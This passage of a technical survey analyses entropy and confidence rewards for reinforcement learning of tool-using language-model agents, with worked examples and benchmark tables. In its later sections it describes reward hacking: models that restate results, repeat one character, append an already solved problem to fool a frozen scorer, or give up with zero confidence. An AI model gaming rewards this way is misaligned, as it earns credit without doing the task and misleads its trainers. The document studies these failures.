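Lindley's theorem also requires weighting each result by its probability under the agent's own prior. As Gureckis explains, evidence can raise entropy even on average if that prior is a poor match for the world. Suppose the model gives its first guess a probability of 0.9 but is right only half the time. Contradicting documents will then appear in 45% of searches instead of the 17% the model expects, and the average entropy afterwards will be 0.37 nats, higher than before the search. The average rises here whenever the model is right less than about 62% of the time. So for a badly overconfident model, useful searches should tend to raise entropy. This might be why Llama's useful searches raised it slightly in the pilot, though the rise was small enough to have other explanations.

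Rewarding the shift in belief instead would credit the contradicting document, but a large shift may be in the wrong direction. Duersch and Catanach (2020), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, illustrate this with a classifier for handwritten digits. They computed how informative its prediction was while treating a wrong label as the truth, and again after correcting the label. Neither Lindley's measure nor the Kullback–Leibler divergence changed, because neither depends on which answer is correct. Their alternative averages the change in log-probability over what is now known to be true. By this measure, the document naming Clara scores ln(0.47/0.10), or +1.55 nats, if she wrote the novel, and −0.53 nats if Anna did. Computing this score requires the correct answer, which the entropy rewards use only to score the end of the rollout.

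The example uses the entropy over two answers, whereas TEPO averages entropy over a segment. If the name appears once in a segment of 100 tokens, a rise of 0.37 nats at that position raises the average by only about 0.004. Any hesitation words the model writes because of the surprise would probably affect the average more. The average may still fall, and the search would then get its bonus by luck.

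### Errors, ambiguous questions and first steps

Error messages are the clearest case of rising entropy, as seen in the AppWorld measurements. Withholding a bonus is reasonable if the code crashed because of a typo, since correct code would have been better. It is less reasonable if the agent ran the code to check its own work. Suppose a model subtracts 1890 from 1927, gets 37 for Lang's age, and then checks the exact dates in Python, which returns 36. The two numbers conflict, so the model is likely to become less certain. The check corrects the answer but earns no bonus, and this rollout's advantage is negative if every other rollout in the group was also right.

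A case study by Cao and colleagues shows that success can depend on what the model does after an error. Two models attempted the same AIME problem, a system of three logarithmic equations, and both wrote code that crashed because of an undefined name. One had already turned the problem into linear equations, so it solved them again with exact fractions and got the right answer, 33. The other had been working with rounded decimals, caused another error while trying to repair its code, and gave up on finding the exact fraction.

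A search may also reveal that the question is ambiguous. If the user asks about *Metropolis* without saying that it is a silent film, a model that interprets the title only as Lang's film will confidently answer 36. A search that also finds the 2001 animated film makes 60 a possible answer. The rise in entropy is justified, and no further search can undo it, because only the user knows which film they mean. The correctness gate makes this worse, because if the reference answer is 36, the careful reply "36 or 60" has an F1 of only 0.5.

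Some calls are useful only because of what they make possible later. An agent looking for a figure in a project folder may have to list 40 files, open the one that describes the others, and then open the right one. After the first call, it has to choose among 40 names, a choice it didn't have before. If they all seem equally likely, the entropy of that choice is ln 40, or 3.69 nats. TEPO-dense compares only the segments on either side of a call, so the first call gets no credit for the fall in entropy two calls later.

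*Align While Search* (2025) gives an example of such a delay. Its agent looks for objects in simulated homes, keeps an explicit probability for each location, and chooses actions by how much information they should provide. In an episode that the paper presents as representative, the entropy of these probabilities rose while the agent explored unlikely places, then dropped sharply once the evidence pointed to the cabinets. The entropy changed more mildly for an agent that chose locations by similarity. This is a single episode, and the entropy is over locations rather than tokens, but the early rise was part of an efficient search.

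### Branching where entropy rises

If a rise in entropy can mean that the model has reached an important choice, a trainer might want to explore that choice more thoroughly. ARPO does this by starting extra rollouts after tool results that raise entropy. Dong and colleagues first sample some complete rollouts for each question and record the entropy of the first $k$ tokens in each. After every tool result, they let the model write $k$ tokens, compare the entropy with the recorded values, and compute

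$$P_t = p_0 + \beta\,\Delta H_t,$$

where $p_0$ is a base value, $\beta$ sets the weight of entropy and $\Delta H_t$ is the normalized change. If $P_t$ exceeds a threshold, the model writes several new continuations from that point. The formula for $\Delta H_t$ divides the summed change by the size of the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary and $k = 50$, the result could never exceed 0.004, so entropy would hardly matter. The code presumably divides by something smaller, such as the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

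In the example with the two sisters, ARPO might branch after the document naming Clara. One continuation dismisses the document and answers "Anna", while another searches again and answers "Clara". Each continuation gets an advantage based on its own outcome, and the text they share gets the average of these advantages. If Clara is the correct answer, training favors searching again over dismissing the document. ARPO's reward depends on correctness and format, not entropy, with an extra 0.1 for a correct answer that used both search and Python.

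With Qwen3-8B, ARPO answered 38.8% of the GAIA questions correctly, compared with 32.0% for GRPO, or seven more questions out of 103. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO made about half as many tool calls as GRPO during training because branches reuse shared results. Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as the weight on entropy increased to 0.4, but was lower at 1.0. They suggest that relying too heavily on entropy makes the rollouts less diverse.

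AEPO addresses this problem. When Dong and colleagues examined ARPO's training runs, they found that 93.4% of the branches came from just one to three rollouts per question. High-entropy turns tend to follow one another, so an agent that is lost in one rollout can use up the whole branching budget. AEPO multiplies the score by a penalty:

$$P_t = (p_0 + \gamma\,\Delta H_t)(1 - 0.2\,l),$$

where $l$ is the number of consecutive high-entropy branches so far in that rollout. After five, the score is zero. With this penalty, the branches could spread over all eight initial rollouts.

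AEPO also adjusts the split between complete rollouts and branches. The number of complete rollouts is

$$m = 16\,\sigma\bigl(0.2\,(H_{\text{question}} - H_{\text{tools}})\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is 0.5 at zero, and the two entropies come from the start of a trial rollout and from the text after its tool results. At this setting, the adjustment is small. Even if entropy is a full nat higher after the tools, $m$ only falls from 8 to 7.2.

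AEPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on GAIA to 45.6%, which is seven more correct answers than with ARPO. Other teams got less from both methods. Li and colleagues found that neither clearly beat GRPO. When Cao and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on mathematics, AEPO averaged 26.1% on seven benchmarks, while SimpleTIR, which discards rollouts with malformed turns, averaged 40.2%. AEPO's accuracy also declined late in training. The benefit of branching at high entropy therefore seems to depend a lot on the starting model and the rest of the training method.

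### Stronger updates for uncertain tokens

TAO-RL, the method by Cao and colleagues, uses high entropy to change how strongly the model learns from what it has already written. It selects the 20% of tokens after tool results with the highest entropy and multiplies their advantages by

$$1 + a\,z_t, \qquad a = 0.01,$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy exceeds the average. AEPO applies a similar factor to all tokens, not just those after tool results.

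Cao and colleagues describe this as a bonus for exploration, but the factor also applies to negative advantages. It reinforces uncertain choices more strongly in successful rollouts and discourages them more strongly in failed ones. The model therefore learns more from the outcome at the points where it was uncertain, but it earns no reward for the uncertainty itself.

The adjustment is tiny. A token three standard deviations above the average gets a factor of 1.03. Even so, adding the entropy part to the filtering of rollouts raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 41.6% to 45.4%. Filtering alone had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 41.6%. It discards wrong rollouts in which every tool call failed, and questions for which the rollouts were all right or all wrong.

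The entropy factor probably did not cause the whole gain of 3.9 points. When Cao and colleagues reduced $a$ to 0.001, which almost switches off the factor by limiting most adjustments to a few tenths of a percent, accuracy was only slightly lower on most benchmarks. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from variation between training runs or from other differences between them. Increasing $a$ to 0.1 substantially lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks they tested.

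### Uncertainty about wording

ARPO, AEPO and TAO-RL all assume that high entropy marks an important choice. *APPO* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model continue from many points in its rollouts and checking how often the continuations succeeded. If a token marks an important choice, some continuations should succeed and others fail. Tokens with higher entropy did not consistently produce more varied outcomes. The highest-entropy tokens were also spread throughout the reasoning rather than concentrated at tool calls.

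Some of the high-entropy tokens, such as "verify" and "break", can change the course of a solution. Others were "march" and "november". Wang and colleagues think the model was uncertain about these mainly because they are rare.

APPO therefore combines a token's entropy with a measure of how much more likely the text after it is under the current model than under the earlier version that generated the rollout. If training has made that text more likely, the token probably led to a useful continuation. The weight on each later token depends on its distance, halving every 32 tokens. APPO standardizes this measure and the entropy within each rollout, multiplies them, and branches at the tokens with the highest products.

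These are the average scores on ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| ARPO | 55.3 | 58.3 |
| AEPO | 56.3 | 60.1 |
| APPO | 57.4 | 62.2 |

Wang and colleagues also ran APPO using entropy alone to choose the branching points. The average on the five question-answering sets fell from 58.1% to 56.3% with Qwen and from 57.9% to 57.0% with Llama, still above ARPO's 52.7% and 55.8%. The second quantity therefore helps, but APPO keeps more than half of its lead over ARPO on these sets without it. Entropy seems to be a usable but imprecise guide to where to branch.

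The objection also applies to rewards for falling entropy. A biography full of dates and unfamiliar names may lead the model to write more rare words, which raises the segment's average entropy even if the biography answers the question. TEPO would then withhold the bonus because of the result's vocabulary.

### Whether the two approaches conflict

Rewarding a fall in entropy is compatible with exploring after a rise, even for the same tool call. If entropy jumps right after a result and then settles, ARPO may branch at that point and TEPO may still give the call its bonus.

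The methods also affect different text. In a rollout that correctly answers "Clara" after two searches, entropy rises after the first search and falls after the second. TEPO-dense therefore gives no bonus to the text before the first search and the full bonus to the text between the searches. TAO-RL would strengthen the positive advantages of the most uncertain tokens between the searches. Both methods therefore encourage the model to search again after a surprise, but only TEPO-dense gives less credit to the decision that led to the surprise.

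Mistakes also do less harm in ARPO than in TEPO-dense. If ARPO branches at a token where the model was choosing between two names for a month, it wastes a few samples, but the answers still determine which continuations to reinforce. If TEPO-dense misscores a search for the same reason, the error goes directly into the advantage. A signal that is only loosely related to usefulness is therefore safer as a guide to where to sample than as a reward. Li and colleagues conclude only that good tool calls are "often" accompanied by a fall in entropy, which is a weaker claim than the one needed to justify their reward.

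The approaches could still work against each other over a long training run. If a reward teaches the model to avoid calls that raise entropy, ARPO will find fewer places to branch. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that tool-using agents trained more effectively when their output had higher entropy. In its experiments, raising the clipping limit, which caps how much each update can increase a token's probability, increased exploration and sped up early progress for both models, but raising it too far slowed convergence and hurt reasoning. Agents therefore seem to need moderate uncertainty during training, which a reward for every decrease in entropy does nothing to preserve.

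## Falling entropy and confident error

Rewarding falling entropy means treating a tool call as useful if it is followed by a drop in entropy. But a false document can also lower entropy, by making the model more certain of a wrong answer.

Suppose an agent has to name the engineer who designed a bridge, and its model hesitates between four names. The correct one is Dahl. A search returns a fluent but mistaken article that credits Berg. These are the model's probabilities before and after reading it, and after reading an accurate article instead:

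| | Dahl (correct) | Berg | Costa | Endo | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| After the article crediting Berg | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| After an article crediting Dahl | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Entropy falls by 0.78 nats in both cases because it depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which answers they belong to. Connectives and copied text also distort token entropy. A better measure of the model's uncertainty could correct for that distortion, but it wouldn't help distinguish the two articles, because this example already uses a perfect measure.

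### Calibration

How often this happens depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 85% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.85 are correct. Answers based on the mistaken article would be among the other 15%, but when confidence rose from 0.30 to 0.85, the new answer would usually be correct. Some misleading searches would still earn a bonus, but far more bonuses would go to useful ones. The reward therefore depends on models staying calibrated after they read a tool result.

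The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. A model that gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 right has an error of 0.30. But a low error doesn't make confidence informative. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence always equals its overall success rate, even though that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

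### Stated confidence after search and after code

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how tools affect a model's confidence in its mistakes. They compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three settings: without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was search for NQ, a set of real search-engine questions, and for HotpotQA, and Python for the mathematics sets. The model stated its confidence in each answer. These are its average confidences on the questions it got wrong in all three settings:

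| Tool | Question set | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | NQ | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Python | AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| | AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while Python made it less confident in them. The differences between the first and last settings were statistically significant. Search also raised the model's accuracy on NQ from 15.5% to 43.1% after training.

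Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine returns results whether or not any of them answers the question. The model may then become more confident in its answer because it has searched.

The model was still poorly calibrated with Python. A confidence of 0.868 is very high for answers that are all wrong, and the trained Python agent had a calibration error of 0.69 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.53 for the trained search agent on NQ. Coding agents can also be overconfident about their own finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a GPT-based agent that estimated whether such work would succeed had a calibration error of 0.42, which fell to 0.30 when it was told to look for bugs first.

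The finding about search also holds for larger models. According to *Look It Up* (2025), web search raised overall accuracy but also increased calibration error, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles in total and put one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could keep searching and several true articles contradicted the false one. The agents seldom searched much further, and their stated confidence stayed high.

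The models stated all these confidences as numbers, and token entropy can behave differently. A model can write "95%" after high-entropy reasoning, or "60%" in a sentence where it gave every word a high probability, so a rise of 0.07 in stated confidence can't be converted to nats. The contrast between search and Python may not carry over to token entropy either, since useful Python calls lowered it more than useful searches did in the pilot by Li and colleagues. Xuan and colleagues also compared settings, so their averages don't show how any single call changed the model's confidence. Still, the results make it plausible that misleading searches often lower entropy, and other researchers have measured this more directly.

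### Token probabilities after a misleading document

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, had two older 7-billion-parameter models answer questions with and without retrieved documents. They estimated entropy from the probabilities of ten sampled answers. For Llama 2, these are the shares of cases in which entropy fell once the model had read the documents:

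| Effect of the documents | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 77% | 70% | 88% |
| Right answer became wrong | 49% | 33% | 62% |

The pilot gave only average changes, but these figures show how often the sign of the change is right in individual cases. Entropy fell more often when the documents helped, so the sign is somewhat informative. But entropy also fell in a third to three-fifths of the cases where the documents did harm. Semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording, fell in more of the harmful cases (64%, 45% and 71%).

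Irrelevant documents could lower entropy too. On PopQA, adding one reduced Llama 2's average entropy from 1.29 to 1.11. Entropy rose very slightly on questions where the answer stayed the same, so the fall must have come from questions where the document changed the answer.

*LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy after misleading passages in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the pilot. Each of 5,008 questions came with ten Wikipedia passages, and the model answered the question once from each passage alone. Two other language models judged 28.9% of the passages misleading. The entropy of the first answer token averaged 1.22 nats after the misleading passages and 1.33 nats after the rest.

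Hsu and colleagues then kept only the answer with the lowest entropy for each question. Their figures show what kind of passage this rule selects:

| Passage | Random choice | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to an exactly correct answer | 23.5% | 40.4% |
| Misleading | 28.9% | 30.3% |
| Neither | 47.6% | 29.3% |

(The last row is the remainder, and is approximate because a few passages fit both descriptions.)

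The rule selects many more helpful passages, which almost entirely replace passages that are neither helpful nor misleading. Low entropy therefore seems to indicate that a passage contains something that looks like an answer, whether or not it is true. This signal is useful for training a search agent because most poor searches in Li and colleagues' analysis returned irrelevant results, but it does not protect against false ones. Better search engines may not solve this problem, since the share of misleading passages ranged from 20.3% to 35.0% across retrieval systems and tended to be higher with stronger ones.

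Hsu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a sentence that raises entropy after misleading passages. They insert the resulting sentence after every passage, as a warning that the text may be about a similar entity instead of the one in the question. It raised entropy by an average of 0.258 nats for passages that led to wrong answers and 0.007 nats for those that led to right ones. With the warning, the share of selected passages that were misleading fell to 26.0%. A trainer could measure entropy with such a warning in place, but finding the sentence required correct answers and two judge models, and the improvement was modest.

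Other measurements give more support to entropy as a sign of error. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), token entropy correlated at 0.85 with the rate of hallucination over 2,000 answers based on retrieved text. Of the answers below 0.6 nats, 94% were factually grounded. Manual inspection traced 67 of 100 high-entropy failures to passages that were related to the question but factually contradictory, so such passages often do leave a model uncertain. But the inspection covered only high-entropy failures, so it can't show how often a false passage produces a confident error.

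The signal can also disappear. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often answered in a word or two, with a probability above 0.999 for every token, whether they were right or wrong. TEPO counts any fall in entropy, however small, so tiny fluctuations would determine which calls earn a bonus when entropies are this close to zero.

### What the correctness gate lets through

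The correctness gate prevents the reward in the simplest case of confident error. If the agent reads the article crediting Berg and answers "Berg", F1 is zero, so the search gets no reward.

A search that leads to a partly wrong answer still receives part of the bonus, though, because the bonus scales with F1. If the question is when *Metropolis* premiered and a false page leads the agent to answer "10 March 1927" instead of "10 January 1927", F1 is 0.67, so the misleading search receives two-thirds of the bonus it would get in a fully correct rollout.

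Misleading calls also get through when the agent recovers from them. Suppose that after reading the article on Berg, the agent searches again and finds an archive record that credits Dahl:

| | Dahl (correct) | Berg | Costa | Endo | Entropy (nats) | Reward at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.37 | – |
| After the mistaken article | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
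| After the archive record | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The agent answers "Dahl", so the gate is fully open, and the bonus goes to the search that misled the agent rather than the one that corrected it. If every rollout in the group goes this way, TEPO-dense gives the first search an advantage of +1 and the second −1. It therefore discourages the agent from checking a second source, a step the agents in the artificial internets failed to take. Li and colleagues don't report how many poor calls lowered entropy in rollouts with correct answers, so it is unclear how common this is.

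If the answer key contains the same mistake as the false article, the gate rewards the agent for accepting the mistake. The gate can also fail on yes-or-no questions, because an agent that has been misled about who directed two films may still correctly answer that the films had different directors.

Some tasks, such as writing a report on a new subject, have no answer key. Li and colleagues correctly describe the entropy change as independent of task-specific annotations and external evaluators, but both of their rewards need a reference answer. A trainer could use a language model as the grader, but the grader might also accept a confident report based on a false source. Without any gate, the article crediting Berg would earn the full bonus. Giving up might earn it too, because models trained to decline unanswerable questions write "I don't know" with very low entropy, according to *Epistemic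 Observability in Language Models* (2026).

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Xuan and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence by rewarding calibration directly. Their agents state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with the final answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first reward is

$$R = c - \lambda\,(q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $q$, the expected penalty is $\lambda\,[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,]$. For any positive $\lambda$, this is lowest at $q = p$, so the model's best policy is to report its actual probability of being right.

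The weight still matters, because at $\lambda = 1$ a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. If the model reports its true chance of success $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p^2$, so raising that chance from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under a plain reward for correctness. On hard questions, the model therefore gains little by trying and can avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. At $\lambda = 1/3$, every correct answer earns at least 0.67 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.

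Xuan and colleagues' own proposal, the margin-separated reward, has different weights for right and wrong answers:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\,\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. They trained three models on NQ and HotpotQA and also tested them on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions outside the training data. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in percent and calibration error in brackets:

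| Reward | NQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1 (0.528) | 27.4 (0.699) | 34.8 (0.610) |
| Brier-based, $\lambda = 1$ | 22.3 (0.091) | 24.3 (0.148) | 21.2 (0.027) |
| Brier-based, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 44.5 (0.307) | 28.5 (0.329) | 35.8 (0.203) |
| Margin-separated | 45.5 (0.303) | 29.2 (0.286) | 36.6 (0.192) |

At $\lambda = 1$, the model became very well calibrated but lost about half its accuracy on NQ. Its calibration error equalled its Brier score on each of the three sets, which suggests that it nearly always output a confidence of 0 or 1. It seems to have learned to give up on many questions and report that it had. The other two rewards cut calibration error by about half or more on HotpotQA and SimpleQA-verified, and by about 40% on NQ, without reducing accuracy.

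The last two rewards are also closely related. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, the margin-separated reward is exactly $1 + \beta$ times the Brier-based reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. GRPO removes the constant factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Training with $\beta = 1/2$ would therefore be the same as training with $\lambda = 1/3$, apart from the relative size of the penalty for badly formatted output. If the two weights differ, a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right. For example, when $\beta_1$ is twice as large as $\beta_2$, a model that is right half the time maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.67.

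The margin-separated reward also helped the Python agent, but only reduced its calibration error on AIME 2024 from 0.69 to 0.57. These rewards act on the confidence the agent states at the end of a rollout and don't score individual tool calls. A model can learn to state a confidence of 0.2 while still writing with low token entropy, so these rewards wouldn't make an entropy decrease a more reliable sign of a useful search.

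### TRUST: certainty about the decision to call a tool

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Its method, TRUST, trains a model to choose among four actions: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, and saying that the request can't be met. Each training example is labeled with the correct action.

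TRUST measures uncertainty by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a response. Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token and higher otherwise. For each training question, TRUST computes a margin $m$, the average perplexity of responses with a wrong decision minus that of responses with the right one, and the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{0.1}\right) R_{\text{decision}},$$

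where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $R_{\text{decision}}$ is 3 for the right decision, 2 for confusing a direct answer with a tool call or a question to the user with a refusal, and 1 for any other mistake. If wrong decisions have a perplexity 0.1 higher than right ones, the factor is 0.73. If the margin is reversed, it is 0.27.

The test was When2Call, a benchmark for this choice, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking as the model. GRPO used the same reward with the factor fixed at 1:

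| | Before training | GRPO | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Overlap in perplexity between right and wrong decisions | 34.5% | 70.2% | 35.3% |
| Unsupported tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| False direct answers | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |

Training with plain GRPO made the model almost as certain of its wrong decisions as of its right ones, while training with TRUST kept the difference in certainty about as large as it was before training. The TRUST-trained model made more unsupported tool calls than the GRPO-trained model but gave far fewer false direct answers.

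It is less clear why the factor helps. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a repulsive force that pushes wrong decisions towards higher uncertainty. But all sampled responses to a question share the same factor, so no response can earn more than the others by widening the margin. Within a group, the factor only changes how much the decision counts relative to the format and the answer. The decision counts most where the model is already more certain of right decisions than of wrong ones. This may be enough to explain the improvement, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

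Unlike TEPO, TRUST takes into account whether the model is certain of the right decision. It can do so only because its training examples specify that decision. The model makes the decision before it sees the tool result, so an agent trained this way could correctly decide to search for the bridge's designer and still believe the article that credits Berg.

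## What training on the signal does to it

In the pilot by Li and colleagues, useful calls lowered entropy more than poor ones, but no model in it had received a reward for lowering entropy. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, and people who design rewards run into it too.

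An entropy change depends partly on what the tool returned and partly on how the model writes. Suppose useful calls lower segment entropy by 0.03 nats on average and poor calls leave it unchanged, and the model then learns to restate every search result before it continues. Copied text has low entropy, so this habit lowers average entropy by another 0.04 nats after every call. Useful calls now lower entropy by 0.07 nats and poor ones by 0.04. The difference is still 0.03, but both kinds of call receive the bonus. The correctness gate doesn't prevent this, because restating a result rarely makes the answer wrong.

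### Entropy changes before and after training

Figures from Li and colleagues show a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini judged the deep-search calls of their Qwen3-8B model before reinforcement learning and after training with each reward. The average changes below are in thousandths of a nat and give the three benchmarks equal weight:

| Model | Calls | Share useful | Change after poor calls | Change after useful calls | Gap |
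|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15,124 | 14.0% | −2.60 | −25.10 | 22.5 |
| TEPO-sparse | 3,365 | 16.4% | −40.50 | −66.84 | 26.3 |
| TEPO-dense | 5,443 | 18.5% | −10.24 | −35.49 | 25.3 |

After training with TEPO-sparse, poor calls lowered entropy more on average than useful calls had before training. The gap between the two kinds of call remained, so the size of the change still gives some information about usefulness. But both rewards use only the sign of the change, and the average change is now clearly negative for both kinds of call.

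If the benchmarks are weighted by their estimated number of calls instead, the average for poor calls was about +2 before training, close to the pilot's +2.72, then −23 with TEPO-sparse and −4 with TEPO-dense. (This assumes that poor calls are spread over the benchmarks in the same way as all calls.) The sign of the average therefore barely separated poor calls from useful ones before training and didn't separate them afterwards. The exception is WebWalker, where the averages with TEPO-dense were +16.71 for poor calls and −17.34 for useful ones, much as before training.

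How much this weakens the reward depends on how widely the changes vary from call to call, which Li and colleagues don't report. If the changes followed a normal distribution, entropy would fall after these shares of useful and poor calls:

| Standard deviation | Before training: useful / poor | TEPO-sparse: useful / poor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 nats | 80% / 53% | 99% / 91% |
| 0.10 nats | 60% / 51% | 75% / 66% |

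With the smaller spread, nearly every call earns credit after training, and the sign has lost most of its usefulness. With the larger spread, the sign still does not work very well, but it is about as useful as it was before training.

The calls improved only a little in quality. TEPO-sparse eliminated 78% of the poor calls but also 74% of the useful ones, and TEPO-dense eliminated 66% of the poor calls and 52% of the useful ones. Accuracy didn't fall, so many of the calls that the judge rated useful were evidently unnecessary. Part of the rise in the useful share could also come from the judge, if it rated more confident text more highly.

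TEPO-sparse probably moved the averages further because, unlike TEPO-dense, it also credits the confident text after a result.

The published comparison has no figures for plain GRPO, so the entropy reward may not be the cause. GRPO-style training often lowers entropy by itself. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies consistently report a rapid loss of entropy, known as entropy collapse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as automatic answer checks.) But a uniform loss wouldn't explain the larger changes, because halving every token's entropy would shrink the average change after poor calls from −2.60 to −1.30.

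A change in the mix of calls might explain them. The last call in a rollout comes just before the answer, where the model may write with more certainty. If every WebWalker rollout had at least one call, last calls would make up 13% of all calls before training, 35% with GRPO and 44% with TEPO-sparse. But TEPO-dense reduced WebWalker calls about as much as GRPO did, and its averages there hardly moved, so the change in mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

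### Rewarding low entropy without checking answers

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses low entropy as the only reward. In its method, RENT, the reward is minus the average token entropy of the response, and training needs no reference answers.

RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 11.0% to 27.0% on 30 AIME problems and from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding only the correct answer format raised the scores to 15.6% and 77.4%. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions in these sets, without using the answers. Only GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had separate test questions. There, RENT beat the format reward for three of six models, and by more than a point only for Mistral 7B (49.2% against 39.3%).

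Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence can make RENT "fail catastrophically". Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, saw this kind of failure when they rewarded low entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B. After a few updates, the model repeated the same character whatever the question. Repetitive text is predictable and so has low entropy, and this model already repeated itself often before training. The 3-billion-parameter version improved at first, then declined steadily while its responses grew longer. RENT may have fared better because it started from models that already followed instructions.

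Zhao and colleagues' own method, INTUITOR, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with reference answers, and it did better than GRPO on two sets of programming tasks. Self-certainty still separated right answers from wrong ones after INTUITOR training, and did so better than after GRPO, although the INTUITOR model was more confident in both right and wrong answers.

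When a frozen copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the model in training learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Around step 100, its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The collapse didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model. This result complicates the advice to use a fixed potential in reward shaping, because a frozen copy can be easier to exploit.

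Zhao and colleagues also trained the model on an equal mix of the self-certainty advantage and the ordinary GRPO advantage. It scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 83.6% and 63.6% from GRPO alone. Training on self-certainty first and correctness afterwards worked better, reaching 67.2% on MATH500 compared with 64.4% for the same amount of GRPO. Confidence may therefore help more as a warm-up than as a permanent part of the reward, though they tried this on only one model.

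### How far training without answers can go

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards that come from the model itself, including low entropy and agreement with the majority of its own answers. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended mainly on the starting model and less on the training settings. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that these rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, which helps when its confidence matches correctness and does harm when it doesn't.

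The number of training questions mattered too. He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 questions, while sets of 512 or more consistently led the model to exploit the reward. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for majority-vote rewards. In a simplified model with two possible answers per question, let $z_i$ be how strongly the model prefers one answer to question $i$. With $N$ questions, it changes at the rate

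$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the average push from the majority vote, $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all questions, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly a shared habit affects each answer. A shared habit might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

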